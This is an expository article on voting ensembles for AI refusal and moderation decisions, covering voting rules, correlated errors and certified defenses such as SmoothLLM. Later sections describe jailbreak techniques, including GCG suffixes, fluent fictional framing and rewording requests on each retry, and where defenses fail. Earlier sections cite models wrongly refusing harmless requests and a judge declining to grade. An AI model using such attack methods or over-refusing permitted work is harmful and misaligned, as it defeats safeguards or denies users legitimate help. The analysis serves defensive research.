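# Sampling and Voting Ensembles for AI Safety Judgments

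## Safety judgments and the ways of combining them

A safety judgment is a decision by an AI system to refuse or answer a request, or to label a text harmful or harmless. Chat assistants make one for every prompt, and moderation systems make one for every post, message or generated reply they check. Any of these decisions can be wrong, and the same system can decide differently when it receives the same input again. One remedy is to combine several decisions on the same input. Machine-learning researchers call the combination an ensemble and the individual decisions votes.

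### Two judgments and two errors

A language model that talks to users judges a request by either helping or declining. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 models and found that they made two kinds of error, refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. Llama-3-8B, for example, declined a harmless request to help build a website for debatable content with a focus on free speech. DeepSeek-R1-7B listed benefits when asked why pregnant women should let their partners make decisions for them.

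Many systems add a guard model, a separate model used only to label text as safe or unsafe. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, distinguish prompt classification, where the guard reads what the user typed, from response classification, where it reads what the assistant wrote. The system can use either one to decide whether to block. Guards also differ in the labels they use. According to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, labels harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals, while Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. Researchers do similar work with a judge, a language model that grades another model's output, for example as harmful or as a refusal.

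A miss lets harmful content through, while a false alarm flags or refuses harmless content. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) gives an example of each. In the false alarm, two models flagged a sentence whose writer said that coming out to their parents had been hard and freeing. In the miss, a third model, OLMo-2-7B, passed the sentence "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", perhaps because the sentence contains no slur.

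Which error matters more depends on the setting, and Hu puts this into a formula for the expected cost per item:

R = (1 − π) · FA + π · λ · Miss

Here π is the share of items that are harmful, FA is the false-alarm rate on harmless items, Miss is the miss rate on harmful ones, and λ is the number of false alarms that one miss counts as. In Hu's tests, OLMo-2-7B had a false-alarm rate of 9.8% and a miss rate of 54.1%, while Gemma-2-9B had rates of 27.2% and 7.5%. If 5% of items are harmful and the two errors count equally, the weighted error per item is about 0.12 for OLMo and 0.26 for Gemma. If each miss counts as ten false alarms, Gemma does better, with 0.30 against OLMo's 0.36. An ensemble that reduces one type of error but increases the other can therefore be better for one operator and worse for another.

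### Why the same input gets different decisions

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token. A higher temperature setting gives unlikely tokens more of a chance, while at zero the model always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, so a new seed means new draws. A single draw can determine whether the model refuses, since a reply that opens with "Certainly" tends to continue differently from one that opens with "I cannot". *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) varied the temperature and the seed and found that models refused a harmful prompt in one run and complied with it in another.

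Setting the temperature to zero does not entirely stop a model from giving different answers to the same prompt. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits. With three digits, for example, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250. Because of this rounding, the order in which a chip adds a long row of numbers can affect the last digits of the total. That order depends on how many requests the server processes together in a batch, which depends on how busy the server is. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which a large open model received the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York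 City". *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the type and number of graphics processors can also change outputs at temperature zero.

Rounding changes the model's top token only where the leading candidates are nearly tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small model on the same text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, all among the 4.3% of steps where the two leading candidates had almost equal scores. In a coarser number format, the disturbance was eight times as large and the top token changed at 320 steps.

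Sampling and voting can do little for a guard that answers greedily with a single label. When Hu reran such decisions with three seeds, the error rates barely changed. OLMo-2-7B missed about half of the harmful items with every seed, so voting over repeated runs would have reproduced the same errors.

### Where several votes can come from

Repeated sampling runs one model several times on the same input. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced a voting version, called self-consistency, for arithmetic and commonsense questions. This method samples many chains of reasoning and keeps the most common final answer. The paper calls it a "self-ensemble" because all the votes come from a single model.

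Taking a majority vote over repeated samples favors the model's most common answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. In principle, this can remove errors that are due to chance. If a model refuses a dangerous request in nine runs out of ten, a single run goes wrong a tenth of the time, while a majority of five independent runs goes wrong less than once in a hundred. If the model instead complies in nine runs out of ten, the same vote makes compliance almost certain.

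Another source of judgments is one model reading altered copies of the input, with words masked, deleted or rephrased. Combining the results is called smoothing, and it is meant to reduce errors that depend on surface form. Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in the instructions, which reversed the model's leaning toward false alarms or misses in four of twelve combinations of model and benchmark. Rewording the instructions reversed it in one of twelve. A vote over both letter orders could cancel such a bias. Voting over altered copies could not help a model that misunderstands the content, because the copies either keep that content or may lose the words that made the text harmful.

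A panel takes its votes from different models. The system in *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), built to find harmful German tweets, has nine voters for each task and decides by plain majority. Its designers used five language models of different families and sizes so that the voters would have different biases. The nine voters are less varied than nine separate models would be, because they come in groups of three that share a model and a training method and differ only in their slices of training data. A panel can remove mistakes peculiar to one model's training, but it will miss a coded insult that none of its models has met.

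### Five votes and the decisions they give

Suppose five voters score one post for harmfulness between 0 and 1, and each flags it at 0.5 or above. The numbers are invented.

| Voter | Score | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | flag |
| B | 0.92 | flag |
| C | 0.45 | pass |
| D | 0.40 | pass |
| E (the cheapest to run) | 0.35 | pass |

The fate of the post now depends on the rule.

| Rule | Condition for flagging | Decision |
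|---|---|---|
| Majority | at least three voters flag | pass |
| k-of-n threshold, k = 2 | at least two voters flag | flag |
| Flag if any flags | at least one voter flags | flag |
| Flag only if all flag | all five voters flag | pass |
| Average of scores | the mean is at least 0.5 (it is 0.618) | flag |
| Cascade, strict entry | E scores at least 0.5, then A flags | pass |
| Cascade, loose entry | E scores at least 0.3, then A flags | flag |

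Majority, "any" and "all" are all rules in which k of the n voters must agree. Engineers have long used such rules to combine sensors, and *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) lists "any" and "all" as OR and AND. Intermediate values of k are also useful. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), fourteen language models checked whether other models' outputs were valid, and four votes against an output were enough to reject it. A simple majority rule would have required eight votes to accept it.

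The choice of k should depend on which error is worse. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, find that the worse a false approval is, the more approvals a committee should require. Their committee members vote to approve, whereas moderators vote to flag, so requiring unanimous approval is equivalent to "flag if any flags". Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, compare the one-vote, majority and unanimous rules for filtering text messages and recommend different settings for different traffic. A bank's login code must not be sent to the spam folder, but when much of the traffic is marketing, it makes sense to accept some false alarms to catch more spam. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) points out that under the one-vote rule, each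 extra classifier raises the false-alarm rate unless the operator makes every classifier stricter. Li and Hai also derive from probability theory that no value of k removes the part of the error that all voters share.

Averaging keeps something that counting throws away. Voters A and B are nearly certain, and the other three lean only mildly toward passing the post; a majority vote treats all five alike. To get a score from a guard model, Liu and colleagues take the raw scores that the model gives to its two label tokens, say u for "unsafe" and s for "safe", and compute

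p(unsafe) = eᵘ / (eᵘ + eˢ)

so that a lead of one point for "unsafe" gives about 0.73. The operator can then weight the voters, as scikit-learn's *Visualizing the probabilistic predictions of a VotingClassifier* does with weights of 2, 1 and 3 in a standard software library. In the example above, giving C, D and E three times the weight of A and B brings the average down to 0.499, and the post just passes. Other ways of pooling scores turn out to be votes in disguise. *Send Probabilities, Not Answers* (2026) includes rules that compare the highest, lowest or median score with a cut of 0.5. With an odd number of voters who use that same cut themselves, these are exactly "any", "all" and majority.

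Averaging can mislead when a model's scores do not match its accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that several widely used guard models made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence, more than their accuracy warranted. An overconfident model shifts the average more than it should.

In a cascade, unlike the other rules, most voters never see most inputs. A classifier that needs little computation checks every input and passes only the suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. Face-detection software worked this way in 2001, discarding most of an image after a quick test. A cascade saves a lot of computation when harm is rare, but if the first classifier misses a harmful input, no later voter can catch it. Under strict entry in the table, voter A would almost certainly have flagged the post, but it never ran.

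### Sorting replies before counting them

Voting requires answers that can be counted. Wang and colleagues note that self-consistency applies only where the final answer comes from a fixed set, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. A guard that outputs "safe" or "unsafe" meets that condition. A chat assistant's replies are free text, and five refusals of the same request may share almost no words, so a person or program must first label each reply "refused" or "complied" and the vote then counts those labels.

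The simplest way to identify refusals is to search for stock phrases such as "I cannot". In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a list of 31 phrases missed 41 of the 94 refusals that human annotators had identified, mostly ones in indirect language. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports better results on another set of replies. Excluding replies on which the annotators disagreed, phrase matching agreed with the human label on 90.0% and WildGuard on 96.3%. Across all replies, WildGuard's agreement was 89.5%. The difficult cases were answers that asked for clarification or gave partial help after stating a limitation, and the right label for these isn't obvious.

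Researchers deal with this by writing rules for specific cases. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a disclaimer followed by the dangerous content counts as compliance, and a reply that only asks for missing information counts as ambiguous. Al Hasan and Biswas split compliance into safe and unsafe, since a model can respond to a harmful prompt without producing anything harmful. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) has a label for unclear replies. Its judge model declined to grade 34 of 800 replies because of its safety training, so a human had to label them.

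Adding votes does not correct the sorter's mistakes when the same sorter labels every reply. Suppose a model declines a request five times by gently steering the user to a helpline, without ever using a stock phrase. A phrase matcher would label all five replies as compliance, so the vote would be unanimous but wrong. A sorter can also create apparent disagreement when the model's decision stayed the same. Larsen traced some apparent changes of decision to the judge instead of the model under test.

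### Reliable compared with what

A five-vote ensemble can outperform one random run of a model and still do worse than the model's greedy answer, the best single member of a panel, or one guard model with a better threshold. A gain over the weakest of these alternatives is little evidence of a gain over the others.

The choice of test inputs matters as much as the choice of comparison. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled 64 answers from a small model for each of 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9%, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions because the model's most common answer to those questions was wrong. These were not safety judgments, but a moderation benchmark full of easy cases could hide the same pattern in borderline cases, where an operator would most want the extra votes.

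Running five voters on every input takes about five times as much computation as running one of similar size, and it can delay the reply. A rule that flags an input on a single vote catches more harm but also raises more false alarms. Anyone claiming that voting makes safety judgments more reliable therefore needs to specify the baseline, the inputs, and the added computation, delay and false alarms.

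## What probability theory says about voting

How much five votes improve on one depends on how often each voter errs and how often the voters err on the same inputs. Ignoring shared errors simplifies the arithmetic but usually greatly overstates the improvement.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose k voters judge one input, with k odd so that there are no ties. (Here k is the number of voters, not the number of flags that a rule requires.) Each voter is wrong with probability e, and the voters err independently, so that learning of one voter's mistake gives no information about the others. The probability that one particular group of j voters is wrong while the rest are right is eʲ(1 − e)ᵏ⁻ʲ. There are C(k, j) ways of picking j voters out of k, and the majority is wrong whenever more than half of the voters are, so

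P(majority wrong) = Σ C(k, j) · eʲ · (1 − e)ᵏ⁻ʲ, with j running from (k + 1)/2 to k.

If five independent voters are each wrong 10% of the time, exactly three are wrong with probability 0.0081, exactly four with probability 0.00045, and all five with probability 0.00001. The majority is therefore wrong about 0.86% of the time, less than a tenth of a single voter's error rate. If each voter is wrong 60% of the time, these probabilities rise to 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, and the majority is wrong 68% of the time.

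The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the general result in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern version with two conditions. Voters must be right or wrong independently of one another, and each must have the same probability, above one half, of being right. The probability that the majority is right then rises as the panel grows through odd sizes, and it approaches 1.

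To see why one half is the dividing line, add two voters to an odd panel. They can change the outcome only if the old panel had a majority of one and both newcomers vote against it. Let

T = C(k, (k+1)/2) · [e(1 − e)]^((k+1)/2).

The two added votes correct a wrong decision with probability T(1 − e) and overturn a right one with probability T · e. The net gain is T(1 − 2e), which is positive when e is below one half and negative when it is above. T shrinks as the panel grows, so each further pair has less effect. With e at 10%, the second and third votes lower the panel's error rate by 7.2 percentage points, the fourth and fifth by 1.9, and the sixth and seventh by 0.6.

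Independence is the harder condition to meet. Voters can fail to be independent even if they do not influence one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that shared evidence, concepts and surroundings all push votes in the same direction. Five samples from one model are generated separately, but they come from the same weights and prompt.

### Why the average error rate misleads

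Suppose a guard model votes repeatedly on each harmful prompt. For 90% of these prompts, each vote has a 0.02 probability of missing the harm, and for the other 10%, the probability is 0.70. Votes on the same prompt are independent.

| Votes | Misses on the easy 90% | Misses on the hard 10% | Misses overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 70% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 78% | 7.9% |
| 5 | 0.008% | 84% | 8.4% |
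| Unlimited | 0% | 100% | 10% |

The true miss rate with five votes is fourteen times the roughly 0.6% that the binomial formula gives for the average miss rate of 8.8%. Voting removes almost all the errors on the easy prompts, but these originally made up only 1.8 of the 8.8 points. On the hard prompts, each extra pair of votes makes the wrong answer more likely.

This model seems competent enough, since it is right 91% of the time on average, but its votes are not independent across the whole collection of prompts. A miss is strong evidence that the prompt is hard, so it raises the probability that the next vote on that prompt also misses from 8.8% to 56%.

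Looking at each type of prompt separately can restore independence, but then the voters are no longer competent on every type. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann treats this as a general dilemma for jury theorems. Holding more shared circumstances fixed makes independence more plausible, but makes it less plausible that voters beat a coin toss in all of those circumstances. The entry offers a theorem that allows competence to fall below one half in some circumstances, provided that it exceeds one half by any given margin at least as often as it falls short by the same margin. Larger panels are then still more reliable than smaller ones, but they do not become infallible. As the panel grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches the share of cases in which competence exceeds one half, plus half the share in which it equals one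 half.

The guard model in the table doesn't meet even the weaker condition, because its competence is 0.30 on a tenth of the prompts and never 0.70. This is why its results can get worse again after three votes. The limit still holds because, by the law of large numbers, the majority ends up right on exactly the 90% of prompts where the model is usually right.

Resampling therefore corrects random errors on an input, but not mistakes the model makes in most of its samples. If the hard prompts had a miss probability of 0.40 instead of 0.70, five votes would cut the overall miss rate from 5.8% to 3.2%, and unlimited votes would cut it to zero. Two models with similar average error rates can respond to voting in opposite ways, so an operator needs to know how error rates vary from prompt to prompt. Error rates varied this way across Bahuguna's science questions, and voting made the results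 worse on most of them.

### One flag, two flags or three

Suppose five independent voters each miss 20% of harmful inputs and flag 1% of harmless ones. If one vote is enough to flag an input, a harmful input gets through only when all five voters miss it, which has probability 0.2⁵ = 0.00032. The ensemble passes a harmless input only when all five voters pass it, so the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049. If k votes are required instead, the probability of flagging an input is the sum of the binomial probabilities of getting k through 5 votes.

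| Flags needed | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One voter alone | 20% | 1% |
| 1 of 5 | 0.03% | 4.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.67% | 0.10% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 0.001% |
| 4 of 5 | 26% | below 0.00001% |
| 5 of 5 | 67% | below 0.00001% |

The one-flag rule almost eliminates misses but multiplies false alarms by five. Requiring two flags produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single voter. This works here because individual voters produce far more misses than false alarms, and a low threshold evens out the two. A plain majority mainly reduces false alarms, which were already rare.

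Operators can use Hu's cost formula to choose between requiring one flag and requiring two. If 5% of inputs are harmful, the one-flag rule is better only when a miss is more than about 140 times as bad as a false alarm. Some operators may well judge misses to be that bad for the gravest categories of harm, but they are unlikely to do so for rude posts.

These figures assume that the five voters err independently on both harmful and harmless inputs. If the voters always agreed, every row of the table would show 20% misses and 1% false alarms. If their errors are partly correlated, the one-flag rule will miss more than 0.03% of harmful inputs, possibly far more, and falsely flag fewer than 4.9% of harmless ones.

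The one-flag rule can also catch prompts that the model misses more often than not. A majority vote will usually miss these prompts, but the one-flag rule misses them only if every draw does. In the example with easy and hard prompts, the model flags a hard prompt 30% of the time, so the probability that five draws all miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. The overall miss rate is therefore 1.7% under the one-flag rule, compared with 8.4% under a majority vote.

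### How many votes a correlated panel is worth

Statisticians summarize shared errors with a correlation, r, which is 0 when two voters' errors are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. To see what it does to a panel, let Xᵢ equal 1 if voter i errs and 0 if not. Each Xᵢ has variance v = e(1 − e), and each pair of voters has covariance r · v. The sum of the k votes contains k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, and averaging divides the total by k²:

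Var(share of wrong votes) = (v/k) · (1 + (k − 1)r).

A panel of m independent voters would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of effective votes:

m = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The value of m is k when r = 0 and 1 when r = 1. For values of r in between, m approaches 1/r as k grows, so a panel with a correlation of 0.25 is never worth more than four independent votes, however many models the operator adds.

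The formula comes from survey sampling, where it corrects for interviewing people who resemble each other. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies it to language models. The formula uses the mean correlation over all pairs of judges, which describes the panel well only if the correlations are fairly similar. As a check that doesn't rely on this assumption, Kohli also divides k by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of pairwise correlations. That eigenvalue is exactly 1 + (k − 1)r when all pairs are equally correlated. The two methods agreed closely on the paper's panel of nine judges, which was worth about two independent votes.

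For the guard model with easy and hard prompts, the correlation between repeated votes over the whole mix is 0.52, which is the variance of the two miss probabilities around their mean (0.0416) divided by v (0.0803). Five draws therefore give 1.6 effective votes, and unlimited draws give 1.9. But the majority of unlimited draws was wrong more often than a single draw, 10% against 8.8%. This can happen because the number of effective votes measures how much the share of wrong votes fluctuates, not how often that share exceeds one half and makes the majority wrong.

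Calculating a vote's error rate from the correlation r between voters' errors requires a further assumption about how those errors cluster. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) uses the beta-binomial model, which gives each input its own error probability, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters e · s and (1 − e) · s, where e is the average error rate and s = 1/r − 1. When s is small, most inputs have an error probability near 0 or 1, so the voters nearly all succeed or nearly all fail together. For five voters with a 10% error rate, the model gives the following results.

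| Correlation r | Effective votes from five | Limit with unlimited votes | Five-vote majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | none | 0.86% |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 10 | 2.9% |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 4 | 5.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2 | 8.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between votes makes the error more than three times what Condorcet's formula, which assumes independent votes, predicts. At a correlation of 0.5, adding four votes removes only a sixth of the original error. In Yang and colleagues' tests with repeated votes from one judge, Condorcet's formula was typically off by eight or nine percentage points and the beta-binomial model by less than one.

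Political scientists and economists worked on this problem long before language models. Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that Condorcet's conclusion can survive correlated votes if the average correlation is small enough. The variance formula makes it easy to see why. By Cantelli's inequality, a standard bound on how far a quantity strays from its mean,

P(majority wrong) ≤ V / (V + (½ − e)²),

where V is the variance of the share of wrong votes. This holds for every pattern of dependence. With an error rate of 10% and an average correlation of 0.1, a very large panel has V = 0.009, and the bound is 5.3%. At a correlation of 0.5 the bound is 22%, worse than the single voter's 10%, and so of no use.

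Ladha (1993) studied juries whose members are interchangeable, meaning that swapping any two leaves all probabilities the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a later generalization in which, given one additional assumption, larger groups of such voters are more reliable but not infallible. Some such assumption is necessary, because repeated draws from the guard model are interchangeable and yet five of them do worse than three. Similarly, Kaniovski (2008) proved that enlarging a jury with positively correlated votes can make it less reliable up to a certain size and more reliable beyond it.

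### The ceiling that no voting rule can pass

The all-wrong rate, w, is the share of inputs on which every voter is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that a rule whose output is always one of the voters' answers can be right on at most 1 − w of the inputs. When every voter is wrong, any answer the rule can return is also wrong.

The theorem covers majority votes, weighted votes, cascades, routers (programs that pick one model to answer each query), and every threshold in the table of flags. Chen credits the idea to Ludmila Kuncheva, a computer scientist who described an imaginary combiner called the Oracle that is right whenever at least one voter is. The ceiling also limits how much a panel can improve on its best member. If the best voter is wrong on 10% of inputs and all voters are wrong together on 4%, no rule the theorem covers can beat the best voter's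 accuracy by more than six percentage points.

With only two labels, the Oracle would flag a harmful input if any voter flags it, and a harmless input only if all of them do. No voting rule can exceed the Oracle's ceiling, and most can't reach it, because following both policies would require knowing in advance which inputs are harmful. For the guard model with easy and hard prompts, five draws are all wrong on 1.7% of harmful prompts, so the ceiling on those prompts is 98.3%. The one-flag rule reaches it, but falls short of the ceiling on harmless prompts because one mistaken draw is enough to flag them.

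Averaging scores gets around the theorem. Suppose five voters all score a post at 0.45 and pass it, because each flags at 0.5. An operator who averages the scores and flags at 0.4 will flag the post even though no voter did. Each voter could also have used 0.4, and the lower threshold will catch more harmless posts. But the example shows that the ceiling applies to a set of yes-or-no votes, not to the models that cast them.

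Pairwise correlations, which researchers already report, don't determine w when there are three or more voters. *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, by Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, shows this with a small example. It lists every way three voters can each be right on exactly six of ten items. Here are two of the 28 possibilities.

| Number of items on which | Panel A | Panel B |
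|---|---|---|
| all three are right | 2 | 4 |
| exactly two are right | 6 | 0 |
| exactly one is right | 0 | 6 |
| none is right | 2 | 0 |
| the majority is right | 8 | 4 |

In both panels, any two voters are right together on four items and wrong together on two. Every pairwise correlation is therefore one sixth, and both panels count as 2.25 effective votes. Yet panel A has an all-wrong rate of 20%, while panel B's is zero. Panel B has the higher ceiling, but its majority is right far less often. All three of its voters are right on four items, where two correct votes would have been enough, and on each of the other six items only one voter is right and is outvoted.

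Across all 28 possible arrangements, the majority is right on between four and nine of the ten items, compared with an average of 6.48 for independent voters. Twelve arrangements beat the independent average, and five do worse than a single voter. Kuncheva, Whitaker and Shipp (2003), in *Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion*, derive such limits more generally and call the two extremes the pattern of success and the pattern of failure. The majority does best when voters fail on different items, so that the correct voters outvote each mistake. Independence is therefore a benchmark rather than the ideal, though it is hard to see how an operator could deliberately obtain models that err on different items.

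In Chen's own, starker example, three voters are each wrong half the time, and no pair's errors are correlated. If exactly two voters err on three quarters of the inputs and none err on the rest, all three are never wrong together. If exactly one errs on three quarters of the inputs and all three err on the rest, they are all wrong 25% of the time. For fully independent voters, the rate would be 12.5%. Finding no correlation between any pair therefore does not establish that a panel is independent.

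The difference matters for larger panels too. Suppose every voter misjudges the same 5% of inputs, perhaps because they contain slang missing from all the voters' training data, and the voters err independently at a rate of 5.3% on the rest. Each voter then has an overall error rate of 10%, and the errors of any two voters have a correlation of 0.47. A five-vote majority is wrong 5.1% of the time, and the all-wrong rate stays at 5% or just above with any number of voters. A beta-binomial panel with the same error rate and correlation has a five-vote majority that is wrong 8.2% of the time, but its all-wrong rate is only 2.2% and keeps falling as voters are added.

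Chen calls the shared 5% a common-mode failure and proves that one popular correlation-based model underestimates the all-wrong rate by a factor that grows without limit as the panel grows. In tests with real models on mathematics problems, the actual rate was about two and a half times the predicted rate.

The remedy is to measure w directly by running all the voters on labeled inputs and counting the inputs that every voter gets wrong. For safety judgments, it makes sense to count harmful and harmless inputs separately, because shared misses and shared false alarms are different problems. Inputs that every voter gets wrong are rare, so estimates of w are imprecise. In one of Chen's tests, every voter was wrong on 16 of 480 questions, which gave a 95% confidence interval from 1.9% to 5.4%.

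### Repeated attempts

A user who meets a refusal can try again. If each attempt gets through with probability q, and the attempts are independent, then the probability that at least one of N attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

An attacker who can retry needs only one success, so repeated attempts help the attacker in the same way that the one-flag rule helps the defense. With a 10% error rate and no voting, at least one of 100 attempts succeeds with probability 0.99997. With five independent votes on every attempt, the chance q that a single attempt succeeds falls to 0.0086, and the probability of at least one success falls to 0.58. The attacker reaches an even chance of success after seven attempts without voting and after 81 with it. Voting multiplies the attacker's work by about twelve and the defender's by five, which helps the defender but doesn't stop an attacker who can keep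 trying.

The calculation assumes independence twice, once for the five votes within an attempt and once for the 100 attempts. The second assumption is doubtful when someone repeats the same request. An average success rate of 0.86% could mean that every request gets through 0.86% of the time. It could also mean that 0.86% of requests always get through and the others never do, in which case repeating a request doesn't help. The formula for independent attempts gives the highest possible chance that at least one repeat of an identical request succeeds, for a given average rate.

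Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, study the cases in between. They give each harmful request its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and assume that attempts are independent only once that probability is fixed. The share of requests that have resisted N attempts is then approximately

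[Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] · N⁻ᵃ,

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. Under plain independence this share shrinks by a constant factor with every attempt. Here it shrinks much more slowly. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, the average success rate is still 10%, but 100 attempts break only 41% of the requests and 1,000 attempts break 53%. Many of the requests in such a collection hardly ever succeed, and a few succeed nearly every time.

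In the example of the guard model with easy and hard prompts, five votes barely helped on a single attempt, lowering the miss rate from 8.8% to 8.4%. Voting helps much more when an attacker sends each harmful prompt 100 times. Without voting, an easy prompt, with a miss probability of 0.02, gets through at least once with probability 0.87, and the hard prompts all get through, so 88% of harmful prompts succeed overall. With five votes per attempt, the probability for an easy prompt falls to 0.008 and the overall figure to 10.7%. Voting almost eliminates the occasional misses on easy prompts, which add little to the single-attempt miss rate but give an attacker who keeps trying a high chance of success.

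That protection lasts only while the attacker keeps sending the same text. Suppose the attacker rewords the request every time, and each new wording has a one-in-ten chance of being a hard prompt for the model. Each attempt then has an independent 8.4% chance of success, so 100 attempts are almost certain to include a success, with or without the votes. An attacker who learns from each refusal doesn't have to rely on chance, and a formula that assumes independent attempts can't bound that attacker's success rate.

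## Formal guarantees from smoothing and from agreement between models

Some researchers have tried to deal with attackers who learn from each refusal by looking for bounds that hold for every input of a certain kind, however the attacker found it. Smoothing derives such a bound from one model's votes on randomly altered copies of the input, while consensus sampling uses the probabilities that several models assign to the same output. Both bounds depend on conditions that often fail in refusal decisions.

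### SmoothLLM and its certificate

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. One automated attack, GCG, searches for a string of characters, usually gibberish, that jailbreaks the model when added to the end of a harmful request. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that randomly changing a tenth of the characters in these strings could cut the attack's success rate to below 1%, and they based a defense on this finding.

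1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change a fixed share of the characters in each. The changes can fall anywhere, because the defender doesn't know where the attack string is or whether there is one.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Label each of the N responses as harmful or harmless.
4. Take the vote. "Harmful" wins only with more than half of the labels.
5. Return one of the responses that agree with the vote.

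The last step means that if most copies produce harmful replies, the user gets one. The fourth means that a tie counts as harmless, so with two copies a single harmless response is enough, much like the one-flag rule. With two copies and a tenth of the characters swapped, GCG's success rate fell from 98% to 13.9% on the model Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2. With more than six copies, the defense could bring it below 1% on both. The defense also gives ordinary users worse answers. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, changing 5% of the characters in 20 copies lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3%.

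The formal guarantee, or certificate, assumes that the attack string is k-unstable, meaning that the attack fails whenever at least k of the string's characters change and succeeds whenever fewer do. Let α be the probability that one altered copy draws a harmless response. Under this assumption, α equals the probability that the random changes hit at least k characters of the string, which the defender can calculate. For one fixed prompt the copies are independent, so the binomial formula from Condorcet's theorem gives the exact probability that at least half of the N responses are harmless and the defense succeeds.

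Real attack strings have no such sharp breaking point. In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) changed increasing numbers of characters in attack strings for two small models and found that the success rate fell gradually and leveled off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with swapped characters, the fitted success rate was 0.292 · e^(−0.376c) + 0.013, where c is the number of changed characters, so the fitted rate never falls below 1.3%.

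They therefore replace the assumption with a looser one, in which an attack may still succeed after k or more changes, but with probability at most ε. Then

α ≥ (1 − ε) · P(at least k characters of the string change).

In their worked example, a company wants to stop 95% of GCG attacks on Llama 2, so it sets ε at 5%. The curve drops below 5% at six changed characters, so k = 6. If the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attack string, and the defense changes 24, the probability that at least six changes fall in the attack string is 0.978. That makes α at least 0.93. Kumarappan and Mehrotra recommend ten copies, which give 99.998% by the formula, although two already give 99.5%.

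Those figures look too optimistic, for the same reason that average error rates were misleading in the example of easy and hard prompts. The looser assumption is about a single attack string, but ε comes from a curve averaged over many strings. Suppose that 95% of strings always fail after six changes and 5% never do. The average success rate is still 5%, but the strings that never fail succeed however many copies are used, so the defense stops 95% of attacks instead of 99.998%. The curve's floor of 1.3% suggests that some such strings exist. The certificate also assumes that the attacker can't adapt the string to the random changes, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra caution that their curves may not apply to other models.

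### Fluent attacks

A jailbreak can also be ordinary prose with no separate attack string to break, such as a request to narrate how a fictional chemist does something dangerous. The certificate then has to treat the whole prompt as the string, and k is larger than the number of characters the defense changes, so the guaranteed α is zero. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, call the certificate "silent" in such cases, because the outcome depends on how the model itself behaves. They tested 100 jailbreak prompts from public sources on six open models and found that character changes could even raise the attacks' success rate.

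The same audit covers erase-and-check, a 2023 defense whose proof doesn't assume that the attack string is brittle. The defense deletes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a limit d. It runs a safety filter on every shortened version and flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker has appended at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the versions is the bare request, so the defense catches the attack at least as often as the filter catches bare requests. But the proof doesn't apply if deleting the end of the prompt doesn't expose a plain harmful request. On the fluent prompts, Pratap and colleagues found that the attack success rate stayed exactly the same no matter how many tokens the defense erased.

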